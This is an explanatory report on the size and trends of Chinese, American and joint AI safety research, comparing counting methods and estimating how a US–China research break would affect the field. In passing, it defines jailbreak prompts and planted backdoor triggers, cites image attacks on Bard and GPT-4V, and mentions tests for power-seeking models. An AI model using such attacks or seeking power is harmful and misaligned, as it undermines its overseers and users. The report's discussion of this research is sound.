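# What AI safety research would lose if academic collaboration between China and the West ended

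## What counts as cross-border safety research, and what would severing it mean?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, unlike capabilities research, which is meant to extend what they can do. The United States publishes the most safety research and China the second most, ahead of Britain, Germany and Canada, according to *Still a drop in the bucket*, a count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Researchers in the two countries write papers together, submit to the same conferences and test each other's models. Their governments are rivals in AI, and both have rules that could restrict this exchange.

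China and the United States produce the most research, so a break between them is the main case here. How much would be lost depends on what counts as safety research and which kinds of exchange the break would stop.

### Four lines of research

Technical safety work falls roughly into four areas. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, includes examples of each from Chinese laboratories.

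Robustness research studies how to keep a model's behaviour reliable under unusual or hostile inputs. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI tested the robustness of Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V by attacking them with manipulated images. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A group at Peking University decoded information about beliefs from the activity of a language model's artificial neurons, which hints that such models represent, to some extent, what people think. Evaluation research measures what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench is a long list of test questions for this purpose, on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. Alignment research tries to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. A team at Microsoft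 Research Asia wrote a library of safety guidelines and combined them with the model's inputs.

These lines of research overlap. An attack on Bard with doctored images also tests how well Bard resists them, so one could reasonably classify it as evaluation.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Researchers disagree about what counts as safety research. Most start from the idea that it is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the Safety Conception. Taken literally, this definition is very broad. It includes work on bias, for example, because a hiring program that turns down qualified women does harm. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed papers, also favours a broad definition and treats the field as part of technological safety in general, rather than tying it to the risk that advanced AI ends humanity.

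ETO also uses a broad definition that includes robustness, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its paper database, staff read 2,806 titles and abstracts and marked each one as safety or not, to train the software that sorts the papers. Other researchers independently judged 256 of them and agreed with the staff only 75% of the time, even though both groups used the same written definition.

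A narrow definition covers only work on highly capable systems and the dangers particular to them, such as misuse for weapons or loss of human control. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, adopt it to criticise it, because they think it leaves out harm to Black communities, but their comparison is also useful for counting papers. They took 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had classed as safety under a broad definition, and sorted them again under the narrow one. Only 27.3% still counted as safety. Another 31% went into a class for the reliability and explanation of ordinary models, and 32% had no safety, ethics or reliability focus by the new standard. Work on stopping a sticker from fooling a road-sign detector is typical of what this excluded, because Silva and Oduro count resistance to attack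 as safety for language models and agents, but not for narrow vision systems.

The choice of which papers to count affects the apparent balance between the four lines of research as well as the total. Concordia AI counted only papers on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) and on AI models for science. Interpretability research looked scarce in China under this rule, partly because much interpretability work uses smaller models.

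The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, makes the sorting harder still, because its last two characters, 安全 (*anquan*), mean both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same"), borrows a simple distinction in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns the harm the surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog has a safety problem, and one that a hacker can steer has a security problem. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but Chinese engineers routinely translate both words as *anquan*. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants them to use a separate word, 安保 (*anbao*), for security.

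A Chinese paper or regulation with 人工智能安全 in its title may therefore deal with loss of control, data protection, or keeping politically sensitive text out of a chatbot. Chinese regulators still focus mainly on information security and content control, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. To handle the ambiguity, Concordia AI wrote "AI safety/security" where the meaning was unclear and left out pure security topics, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. A keyword search would include those topics and overstate China's safety output. Policy experts have had the same problem. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS, came out of a meeting where Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, exchanged definitions of nine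 risk terms.

### How the work crosses borders

The most visible form of exchange is the joint paper, which in the US–China case has at least one author at a US institution and one at a Chinese institution. Roytburg and Miller study co-authorship rather than citation because, they argue, it shows most directly that people have worked together. Joint papers are also easy to count, which helps explain why so much of the evidence is based on them.

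Conferences are a second channel. Big annual meetings such as NeurIPS and ICML play the role in machine learning that journals play in other sciences. Researchers in Shanghai and at Stanford submit to the same meetings and may referee each other's papers. Of the 2,182 narrowly defined safety papers that Silva and Oduro found at ten leading conferences, 97% appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing meetings and the rest at three ethics conferences. A rule that excluded one country from the general meetings would therefore affect safety work along with everything else.

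Researchers can also read each other's work without any contact. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) treats reading separately from collaboration, and maps one network of countries from co-authorships and another from citations for 1990 to 2023.

Researchers also share data and models across borders, especially open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, study and modify. Silva and Oduro, who list addresses in Belo Horizonte and New York, used two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to classify 69,290 abstracts and checked samples with Google's Gemma. Their study relied on Chinese models, but a count of US–China joint papers would not include it. Such a count would also leave out the attack on Bard and GPT-4V if all its authors listed Chinese institutions, even though it targeted American models.

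Finally, researchers move between countries and take their knowledge with them. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 Chinese researchers at US institutions who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had returned to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. When one of the 87 writes a paper with an American colleague, the databases record it as a purely American paper.

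A count of joint papers thus captures only one of the five channels. The OECD also warns that collaboration figures run too high where many researchers hold posts at two institutions. One person with posts in Beijing and Boston could in principle produce a "joint" paper alone.

### One paper from Beijing, Boston and Oxford

Suppose three researchers, at universities in Beijing, Boston and Oxford, publish a paper on jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The databases classify authors by affiliation, the institution each lists on the paper. The author in Beijing counts as Chinese-affiliated even if she is Canadian, and the author in Boston counts for the United States even if he grew up in Chengdu and took his first degree at Tsinghua. If he moves to a university in Shanghai next year, this paper will still count for the United States, but his next one will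 count for China. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research counts, explains this rule with the example of a professor who moves from Texas to Tokyo.

Companies can be hard to classify by country. Concordia AI includes ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, on its list of key Chinese safety groups, but left it off its map of where in China the groups sit because researchers based in the United States had done the work. The same list includes Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory owned by an American company.

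Under full counting, a paper with authors in China, the United States and Britain counts as one whole paper for each country. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) follows this rule. In counts of collaboration, the same paper appears three times, once for each pair of countries, according to ETO's *Documentation* for its cross-border data. Adding another author from one of these countries would not change either count.

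Countries' percentage shares can therefore total more than 100%. If the whole literature consisted of this paper and one other, written entirely in Boston, the United States would have a share of 100%, China 50% and Britain 50%, for a total of 200%. Splitting one credit per paper equally among its countries would instead give about 67%, 17% and 17%. Both methods are valid. Full counting measures how many papers involved each country, which is closer to what matters for severance, but the shares overlap, so they can't be added up, and China's share includes work done jointly with other countries.

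The number of joint papers doesn't show how many papers would be lost if collaboration ended. A researcher in Boston who could no longer write with a colleague in Beijing might do a similar study with someone in Boston instead. Such substitution makes the loss smaller than the count suggests, but the count also leaves out collaboration that doesn't appear in author lists, which makes the loss larger.

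### Three grades of severance

Severance, the end of scientific exchange, can be divided into three grades, each of which adds to the one before.

In the mildest case, joint papers stop. The jailbreak study would not exist in that form, and the researchers would lose access to each other's unpublished data, half-working code and failed experiments. They could still meet at NeurIPS, referee each other's submissions and download each other's models. Machine learning as a whole has already moved some way in this direction. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the share of international collaboration between 2020 and 2024 to less work between China and the United States. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, according to which joint US–China publications on AI roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in the final year. Safety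 research may not have followed the same path.

The second grade ends shared conferences and the movement of researchers. Chinese researchers would no longer referee Western papers, and Chinese students would no longer go to Western universities. Researchers could still read each other's work almost as easily as before, since most papers in the field appear online in full before any conference accepts them. The damage would probably build up slowly, because students who could not go abroad would not be there as colleagues a decade later.

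At the third grade, each side loses access to the other's papers, data and models. Silva and Oduro could not have used DeepSeek, and Tsinghua's researchers could not have tested Bard. Each side would keep only what its people already know or have copied. That would include many open-weight models, whose release *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes as irreversible. A complete cut would be very hard to enforce, but partial versions exist. ETO says that Chinese policies have made data on Chinese-language publications difficult to obtain, so it restricts its Almanac to papers with an English title or abstract. China brought in new export controls on AI in 2026, though Concordia AI judged them "not the end of open weight" in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

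### Partners and go-betweens

If two countries stop collaborating, researchers in other countries can still work with both. An author in Oxford could write one paper with colleagues in Beijing and another with colleagues in Boston, and carry ideas between them. Europe may be less able to play this role than that example suggests. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* finds that Britain and Germany, both major producers of AI research, have integrated with the United States but not with China.

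Singapore has taken on the role more deliberately. It hosted a meeting of AI scientists in April 2025, which led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and a second meeting in May 2026 with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. The steering committee for the 2026 edition includes Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, and Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley. The *Consensus* argues that rivals can share some safety work without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety. But it is a list of research priorities, and an annual meeting to agree on what to study cannot replace the daily exchange of drafts, reviews and downloads.

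Hong Kong links Chinese and Western researchers, but it also complicates the statistics. Concordia AI includes work from the University of Hong Kong in its survey of China, while ETO warns that special administrative regions may appear in its data as separate "countries". A paper by researchers in Hong Kong and Boston can therefore count as a US–China paper in one dataset and not in another. ETO also omits any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year. In a field as small as safety, this can remove the links of an intermediary like Hong Kong from the data even when the researchers are still writing papers together.

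## What share of AI safety papers has Chinese or joint US-China authors?

In ETO's newest count, which covers 2019 to 2024, 12% of AI safety papers have a Chinese-affiliated author and 21% have an American-affiliated one. Joint US–China papers are much rarer. A rough calculation from ETO's totals suggests they make up about 2% of safety papers. The usual figures for joint papers cover AI as a whole, where they account for about 3% of the papers at one leading conference.

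### How ETO finds safety papers

Research databases have no agreed category for AI safety, so ETO built its own from the Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles that it maintains with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The articles come from five sources, including the preprint server arXiv and the open catalogue OpenAlex. One set of models picks out the papers on AI, and another model then identifies which of those concern safety.

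ETO defines safety research as work meant to ensure that AI systems in real use do their job with few harmful side effects. The definition covers robustness, explainability, alignment and bias, as well as monitoring, testing, user training and how AI systems coordinate with people. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning and the use of AI to solve safety problems in other areas, such as detecting intruders in a computer network. It also excludes new methods that only make models more accurate, although accuracy has some bearing on robustness.

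ETO's staff supplemented their 2,806 hand-made labels using weak supervision. They added 15,000 unlabelled AI papers and wrote 83 simple rules for guessing whether a paper was about safety. Most of the rules were based on keywords, publication venues or dates, and 14 were based on whether a paper belonged to a cluster of similar texts. Each rule is crude on its own, but ETO combined them to give each paper a provisional label and trained the final model on those labels.

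When ETO tested this model against the hand labels, 73.1% of the papers it marked as safety research were correctly marked (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the actual safety papers (its recall). The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total. At these rates, a count of 45,000 papers would include about 12,000 that aren't about safety and miss about 8,000 that are.

The precision may be lower in practice. ETO took some of its hand-labelled papers from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety papers are common, but they make up only about 2% of all AI research. When safety papers are that rare, even a low false-positive rate means many other papers are mislabelled as safety research.

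### The Chinese share in three editions

*Still a drop in the bucket*, the second of three editions, covers 2018 to 2023. ETO found about 45,000 safety articles for those years, of which 30% had authors at American organisations, 12% at Chinese ones and 18% at European ones. Among the most cited tenth of each year's articles, the American share was 44%, the Chinese 18% and the European 17%. The first edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, covers 2017 to 2022. The third came out in 2026 and gives figures for single countries but no European total.

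| Years covered | Safety articles | US | China | Europe | US, most cited tenth | China, most cited tenth | Europe, most cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 19% | 58% | 20% | 15% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 18% | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied by the shares) | 21% | 12% | not given | 30% | 16% | not given |

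The American share falls by almost half in the table while the Chinese share stays flat, but much of that fall is probably due to a change in the data. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is 13,500 American papers for 2018 to 2023, yet the newest edition has only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The number should have gone up, because the later window replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improved information on authors' affiliations, which would change how many papers each country gets. The three editions are therefore not a time series and don't show a collapse in American safety research.

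Comparing China with the United States within each edition avoids part of this problem. For every 100 American safety papers, there were 30 Chinese ones in the first edition, 40 in the second and 57 in the third. Among the most cited papers, the figures were 34, 41 and 56. Changes in the data could affect this ratio too, but growth rates within the newest edition, which come from a single set of data, show the same trend. Chinese output grew by 365% from 2019 to 2024.

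Those growth rates also mean that the six-year totals understate China's recent position. If each country's output had grown at a steady pace, China would have published about 460 safety papers in 2019 and 2,100 in 2024, and the United States about 1,500 and 2,500. China would then have gone from 30 papers per 100 American ones in 2019 to 85 in 2024. Output certainly grew less evenly than this, since ETO noted an especially large jump worldwide in 2023, but the near-tripling of the ratio depends only on the overall growth rates.

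The ranking of institutions has also shifted. In the middle edition, Tsinghua University was fifth and the other nine of the top ten were American. In the newest edition, Tsinghua is second with 588 papers, behind Carnegie Mellon with 646, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is third. Tsinghua has the most papers in the most-cited 10% of papers, 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, although Carnegie Mellon's average more than twice as many citations. Chinese companies are further behind, with 162 safety papers from Tencent and 125 from Alibaba, compared with 326 from Microsoft and 241 from IBM.

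In AI research as a whole, unlike in AI safety, China is ahead of the United States. ETO credits China with 25% of AI articles from 2019 to 2024 and the United States with 14%. Among the most cited tenth of articles, China has 33% and the United States 24%. ETO's earlier *The state of global AI research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, also had China ahead in total output, but the United States led among the most cited papers, by 36% to 31%.

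Safety thus makes up a smaller share of AI research in China than in the United States. Dividing ETO's safety counts by its AI counts gives 1.5% for China and 4.5% for the United States. American researchers also lead in AI for medicine, by 21% to 15%, while the two countries are almost level in research on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars. An older CSET study, *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, found a similar pattern. The United States had an unusually large share of the top papers in topics that included AI ethics and safety, while China did in topics that included computer vision and applications of AI to surveillance and industry.

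### Which way the errors push

The most obvious gap in ETO's data is work published in Chinese, much of which ETO can no longer obtain. An article written in Chinese can still count if it has an English abstract and one of the five sources includes it. The missing work must lower the Chinese share, but nobody can tell by how much from ETO's data alone. China's share of safety papers would match its 25% share of AI papers only if ETO had missed about 9,600 Chinese safety papers, well over the 6,772 it found.

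The 25% figure for AI as a whole also leaves out Chinese-language papers. So the language filter explains the difference between AI safety and AI as a whole only if Chinese safety researchers publish in Chinese more often than Chinese researchers in other parts of AI. This is possible for subjects such as content control, where the main readers are Chinese companies and regulators.

Missing affiliations also lower the Chinese share, along with every other country's. ETO keeps papers with no usable affiliation in the total but may not credit them to any country. There seem to be many such papers. The shares of the ten leading countries in safety add up to only 57%, even though a paper with authors in several of them is counted once for each. In AI as a whole, the same sum is 69%. If a third of the safety papers had no known country, China's share of the rest would be 18% and the American share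 32%.

A different counting method gives some idea of how much missing affiliations can matter. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, splits the credit for each paper and uses shares that total 100%, so no paper is left without a country. By this method, China's share of AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, well above ETO's 25%. Part of the difference comes from the later year, for which the data are still provisional, and from a narrower definition of AI. Missing affiliations may explain some of the rest. They would distort the ratio of Chinese to American papers much less, unless one country's papers lack affiliations more often than the other's.

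False positives probably have the opposite effect and inflate the Chinese share, because the papers that the model mistakes for safety research are AI papers on other subjects, and China has a larger share of those. Suppose that 27% of the papers in the count are mistakes and that a quarter of these have Chinese-affiliated authors, as in AI generally. Then only 7% of the genuine safety papers would need Chinese-affiliated authors to produce the reported 12%. This is close to a worst case, because the misclassified papers presumably resemble safety papers more than the average AI paper does. The missed papers could change the result again, and there is no published breakdown of the model's errors by country.

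ETO's broad definition of AI safety includes work on bias, which is heavily American. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of AI bias research, counts 389 papers with US authors and 60 with Chinese ones, or 15 Chinese papers for every 100 American, compared with 57 in ETO's safety data. The Chinese contribution is only 1.5% in work on fairness in general, as opposed to bias in particular technologies. Leaving bias out would therefore raise the Chinese share, but leaving out the robustness of ordinary image-recognition systems might lower it, since computer vision is a Chinese strength. Concordia AI's narrower count of Chinese papers avoids this mixture.

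The newest edition ends with 2024, and ETO warns that the latest two years in its database may be materially incomplete. Because Chinese output has grown so much faster, both gaps make China's share look smaller than it currently is, and the age of the data matters more than it did a few years ago.

The figures for highly cited papers have a separate bias, because ETO counts citations only from articles in its database and so misses those in Chinese journals that the database lacks. CSET found that highly cited Chinese AI papers received only 35% of their citations from outside China. If much of the other 65% comes from journals missing from the database, some influential Chinese papers will fall below the threshold for the most cited tenth.

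Most of these errors make the Chinese share look too small, so 12% is more likely too low than too high. The ratio between the two countries is more reliable than either percentage. It indicates fairly clearly that, up to 2024, China was the second-largest producer of safety research, was catching up quickly, and devoted a smaller share of its AI research to safety than the United States did.

### How many safety papers are joint?

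The American 21% and the Chinese 12% overlap because a joint paper counts for both countries. The effect of the mildest grade of severance depends on the size of this overlap. ETO publishes a dataset of joint papers for each pair of countries, with a separate table for AI safety. However, the figures most often cited in public discussion cover AI in general and are only a proxy for safety.

The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) used ETO's data to show that researchers in the US and China had written more than 46,000 AI papers together over a decade, more than any other pair of countries. Britain was a distant second among China's partners. But the joint US–China papers must be less than 4% of the decade's AI output, since ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017 to 2022 alone.

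A count of papers at NeurIPS produced a similar proportion. The magazine WIRED found that 141 of the conference's 5,290 papers in 2025 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) rounds this to about 3%. WIRED's figure for 2024 was 134 of 4,497. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7% because the conference grew by 18% while the number of joint papers rose by only seven. With so few joint papers, a change of that size could easily be chance. NeurIPS is a reasonable proxy because most safety papers at leading conferences appear at general meetings of this kind, but safety researchers may not collaborate at the same rate as other researchers there.

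CSET found that joint papers accounted for 24% of both countries' highly cited AI publications in 2019. This figure measures something different from the 3%, so the two don't contradict each other.

CSET looked only at the most-cited 5% of AI papers, and it compared the joint papers with the two countries' output rather than the world's. China matched the United States in such papers by 2019, so the figure means that roughly 24 of every 100 top American papers had a Chinese-affiliated co-author, and roughly 24 of every 100 top Chinese papers had an American-affiliated one. The two countries together produced about 65% of the world's highly cited AI papers. On that basis, joint papers were about 9% of the world total, which is still well above 3%.

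Joint papers may be so common among the most-cited papers for at least two reasons. Strong researchers may be more likely to have partners abroad, in which case ending collaboration would affect some of the best work. Or joint papers may be cited more because they reach large audiences in both countries. Chinese papers get most of their citations from within China, so a Chinese co-author could bring an American paper many more readers without making it any better. CSET's figure can't distinguish between these explanations, and it comes from a year that may have been close to the peak of US–China collaboration.

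One can get a rough number for safety with a measure from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* defines the collaboration intensity of two countries as

I = C / √(R₁ × R₂)

where C is the volume of their joint work and R₁ and R₂ are their total research outputs. The square root of the product is the geometric average, which keeps the larger partner from dominating the result. ASPI gives less weight to papers that also have authors in other countries, but whole papers will do for an estimate.

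The intensity of US-China collaboration is the number of joint papers divided by the geometric average of the two countries' output. For AI as a whole from 2019 to 2024, it was 13% (46,000 joint papers divided by about 347,000). For AI safety, the geometric average is about 8,950 papers, so the same intensity would mean about 1,200 joint papers, or 2% of the 56,000 safety papers.

This estimate is probably a little too high, because the 46,000 papers cover ten years and the other totals cover only six. It could be too low if safety research resembles highly cited AI research, which has more joint papers. There is some reason to think it does, since in ETO's figures safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles.

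By this rough estimate, joint US-China papers are 2% of the world's safety papers, about a tenth of those with American authors and about a sixth of those with Chinese authors. A ban on joint papers would therefore leave Chinese researchers with a larger share of their safety research to replace than American researchers, and more reason to look for partners in third countries.

### Is joint work declining?

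Studies of the trend disagree, mostly because they measure different things. The simplest measure is the number of joint papers, which held up for longer in AI than in science generally. An analysis for the Japanese government found that US–China papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, even though international collaboration overall rose by 7%. ETO found that joint AI papers still increased by about 3% that year, though growth had slowed.

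ASPI found a clear decline in joint work between the United States and China across 74 technologies that it considers critical. Its data contain more than 7 million papers, on AI and on other subjects from nanomaterials to quantum technology. Joint work peaked in 2019, and its intensity has since fallen back towards its 2005 level. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations involved scientists in the United States, and by 2024 slightly more than a quarter did. The United States was still China's largest single partner.

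Intensity can fall even when nobody stops collaborating. Suppose each country publishes 100 papers a year, ten of which are joint. The intensity is 10%. If Chinese output then grows to 400 papers while American output and the number of joint papers stay the same, the geometric average rises to 200 and the intensity drops to 5%. Something like this has affected all these studies, because China's share of world output in ASPI's technologies rose from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%. It can't fully explain ASPI's result, though, because the unadjusted volume of joint work has also fallen since 2019.

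The share of China's research with a foreign co-author shows the same effect. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) examined 20 fields and found that this share fell in all of them between 2018 and 2022. It fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering, 11.5 in neuroscience and 17.3 in psychology. If field-specific security rules were the main cause, one would expect a larger drop in engineering than in psychology. The study attributes much of the decline to the growth of China's own research capacity, whereas ASPI attributes it to government policies.

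Another approach is to ask whether two countries collaborate more or less than their activity would predict. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* compares the world network of AI co-authorship with versions in which the links are randomly rearranged. China and the United States have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries, but they collaborate less than the random networks predict, and the gap widened between 2000 and 2021. Because they are the two most active countries, they would write many papers together even if researchers chose foreign partners at random, and the number expected by chance grew faster than the actual number. The study found that from 2017 to 2021 the United States had stronger-than-random ties with 46 countries, while China had them with only 17, mostly neighbours and allies.

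The study covering the longest period is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Science and Public Policy*. They analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and divided the period into four phases. Western countries led the collaboration network until 2009, and China became a second centre between 2010 and 2016. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, while political relations were already getting worse, and the network has been splitting in two since 2022. China now publishes the most, but the United States still has more influence over the network's structure.

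This chronology fits the other results fairly well. The small rise that ETO found in 2021 falls at the end of the peak, and ASPI's turning point of 2019 falls in the middle of it. Some of the remaining difference comes from the choice of papers and how they are weighted. ASPI and Zhang and colleagues both use Web of Science, a commercial index, while ETO also includes preprints, where AI researchers often publish first. Adding three German authors to a US–China paper makes it count for less in ASPI's method, but it remains one full joint paper in ETO's.

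The evidence suggests that the rapid growth in US-China collaboration on AI ended around 2020, and that joint papers have since become a smaller share of what the two countries publish. It is less clear whether the number of joint papers has fallen, and at NeurIPS it was about the same in 2025 as in 2024. The trend for safety papers could differ in either direction. Chinese safety research has grown so fast that the number of joint safety papers may well have risen even as their share of the Chinese total fell.

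### A new break in the data

Later counts will have to account for a change at arXiv, where many AI papers first appear. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap in response to AI, after monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, the limit's first month, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

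The limit could still distort comparisons between countries. It applies to each submitter, so a team can submit through any co-author who has a submission left that month, which is easier for large teams. If joint papers tend to have more authors, their share on arXiv could rise slightly without any new collaboration. A prolific group with few people who can submit may have to wait, or skip arXiv and publish only in a journal or at a conference.

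ETO dates each article by the earliest year in any of its sources, so a preprint delayed from December to January is counted in the next year. A paper that skips arXiv can still enter the database through another source, but usually later. The first figures for 2026 and 2027 may therefore be too low, especially for whichever country relies more on arXiv. With ETO's present delay of about two years, these figures would appear around 2028.

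## How do the shares differ between robustness, interpretability, evaluation and alignment?

Chinese-affiliated authors probably contribute to 12–25% of the world's papers on robustness and on evaluation, and to 9–25% of those on alignment. These are rough, low-confidence estimates. The evidence doesn't support even a range for interpretability. Concordia AI's dataset has the most detailed breakdown by research area, but it covers only China.

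### Concordia AI's dataset of frontier safety papers

For *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI collected preprints and published papers from April 2023 to May 2024. It included papers on frontier models or AI models for science if Chinese authors had contributed substantially. Among general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were strong enough to count, but GPT-3 was not.

Concordia AI's authorship rule is stricter than ETO's. A Stanford paper with one junior co-author in Beijing would count as Chinese under ETO's rule but might not under Concordia AI's. Concordia AI's dataset does include some international work, such as a study of the risks of AI agents in science by a team with one professor from Shanghai. But the report gives no separate total for joint papers, so it can't show how much each line of research depends on collaboration.

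Concordia AI sorted the papers into six categories adapted from the work of the American safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Four match the four lines of research fairly closely. A fifth, systemic safety, covers wider risks such as cyberattacks, the misuse of science and deepfakes. The sixth covers other kinds of monitoring, including calibration, the study of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

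Some topics fit more than one category. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model to make it misbehave later. Concordia AI lists a paper on backdoor attacks under robustness but names trojans as an example of other monitoring, so a count of Chinese backdoor research would have to draw on both. It classes unlearning (making a trained model forget dangerous or private material) as alignment, but another researcher might call it protection against misuse. A test of whether models respect Chinese values such as harmony appears under evaluation, though its subject is alignment.

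Alignment had the most papers in the 2024 edition, and interpretability had far fewer than the other lines of research. Some of this gap exists because the dataset excludes papers that used smaller models. If Chinese groups had written 40 papers each on alignment and interpretability, and all of the alignment papers but only ten of the interpretability papers used a large enough model, the dataset would show four times as many alignment papers.

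### How fast the count has grown

Chinese groups released an average of six frontier safety papers a month in the dataset's first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the following six, or about 130 papers in all.

Concordia AI's new edition, published in July 2026, counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). On these figures, output nearly doubled each year until mid-2025 and then grew at about 70% a year. These rates are uncertain because the earlier figure of 15 is a six-month average, while the later ones may be for single months, which can be unusually high or low because researchers tend to release preprints around conference deadlines.

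The inclusion rule probably exaggerates the growth in safety research. A group that attacked image classifiers in 2021 and attacks chatbots today is now in the dataset, though it may not be doing any more safety work than before. The rule also becomes easier to satisfy over time if the threshold stays near GPT-3.5, since almost any language model a researcher would choose in 2026 is stronger than that.

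Concordia AI's dataset is also small compared with ETO's. It covers 15 papers a month, or 180 a year, while ETO's figures imply about 2,100 Chinese safety papers in 2024. Concordia AI's categories therefore describe less than a tenth of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research. It would be a mistake to apply them to the rest, which includes much work on ordinary image-recognition systems.

The number of groups has risen too. Concordia AI calls a research group "key" if one of its members was among the last two or three authors, who usually supervise the work, on at least three frontier safety papers. Eleven groups met this standard in 2024, and EconoTimes reports that the 2026 edition lists 28 groups, 20 of them at universities. The number of papers nearly quadrupled, so more groups would have reached three even if no new ones had formed. The universities' large share matters more to the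 effect of ending collaboration, because rules on academic exchange would apply to most of the leading groups.

Funding may also influence which subjects Chinese researchers choose. According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues in ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have very little philanthropic funding and few full-time jobs. He also argues that the rules for charities and foreign nonprofits favour work inside established institutions. Independent nonprofits do a good deal of evaluation and alignment research in the West, while similar projects in China mostly need a university, a state-backed laboratory or a company to host them.

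### Does alignment still lead?

The evidence that alignment leads ends in May 2024. EconoTimes reports totals from the 2026 edition but does not break them down by research area, and output has grown so much since 2024 that the old ranking may no longer hold. If the monthly count rose steadily from 36 to 57 between June 2025 and April 2026, Chinese groups released about 510 papers in those 11 months, roughly four times as many as the 2024 ranking was based on.

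In that edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI compared the latest papers with those in its previous report, from October 2023, and found that research topics were already changing. Alignment researchers had moved beyond improving reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and had begun to study how several AI agents could follow social norms together. Evaluation researchers, who had focused on toxic language, bias and forbidden content, were now also testing for power-seeking and for help with chemical or biological weapons. These changes took seven months, so the largest research area could easily have changed in the two years since.

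Evaluation seems the most likely to have gained share, because every new model gives researchers more to test. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI had listed more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations in a separate database, and at least three government-backed institutions had published tests for frontier risks. But alignment papers may have multiplied just as quickly, so evaluation may not have overtaken alignment.

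### A line's place in China is not China's place in the line

Even an up-to-date ranking would show only how Chinese researchers divide their own work. China's share of the world's alignment papers also depends on how many alignment papers everyone else writes. A study of research on AI bias shows that the two measures can differ widely.

*Whose fairness?* covers 692 papers on bias from 2015 to early 2026. They came from searches of five large databases and the proceedings of the main conference on fairness in AI, and from following citations. Each paper was assigned by hand to one of five topics. For 51 papers, the first author, who has usually done most of the work, was at a Chinese institution. The study gives China's share of each topic as a percentage, which can be converted back into numbers of papers.

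| Topic | Papers in the study | Papers with a first author in China | Share of China's 51 papers | China's share of the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General fairness | 319 | 4 | 8% | 1.3% |
| Language models | 151 | 26 | 51% | 17.2% |
| Health | 115 | 5 | 10% | 4.3% |
| Recommender systems | 69 | 12 | 24% | 17.4% |
| Graph-based systems | 38 | 4 | 8% | 10.5% |

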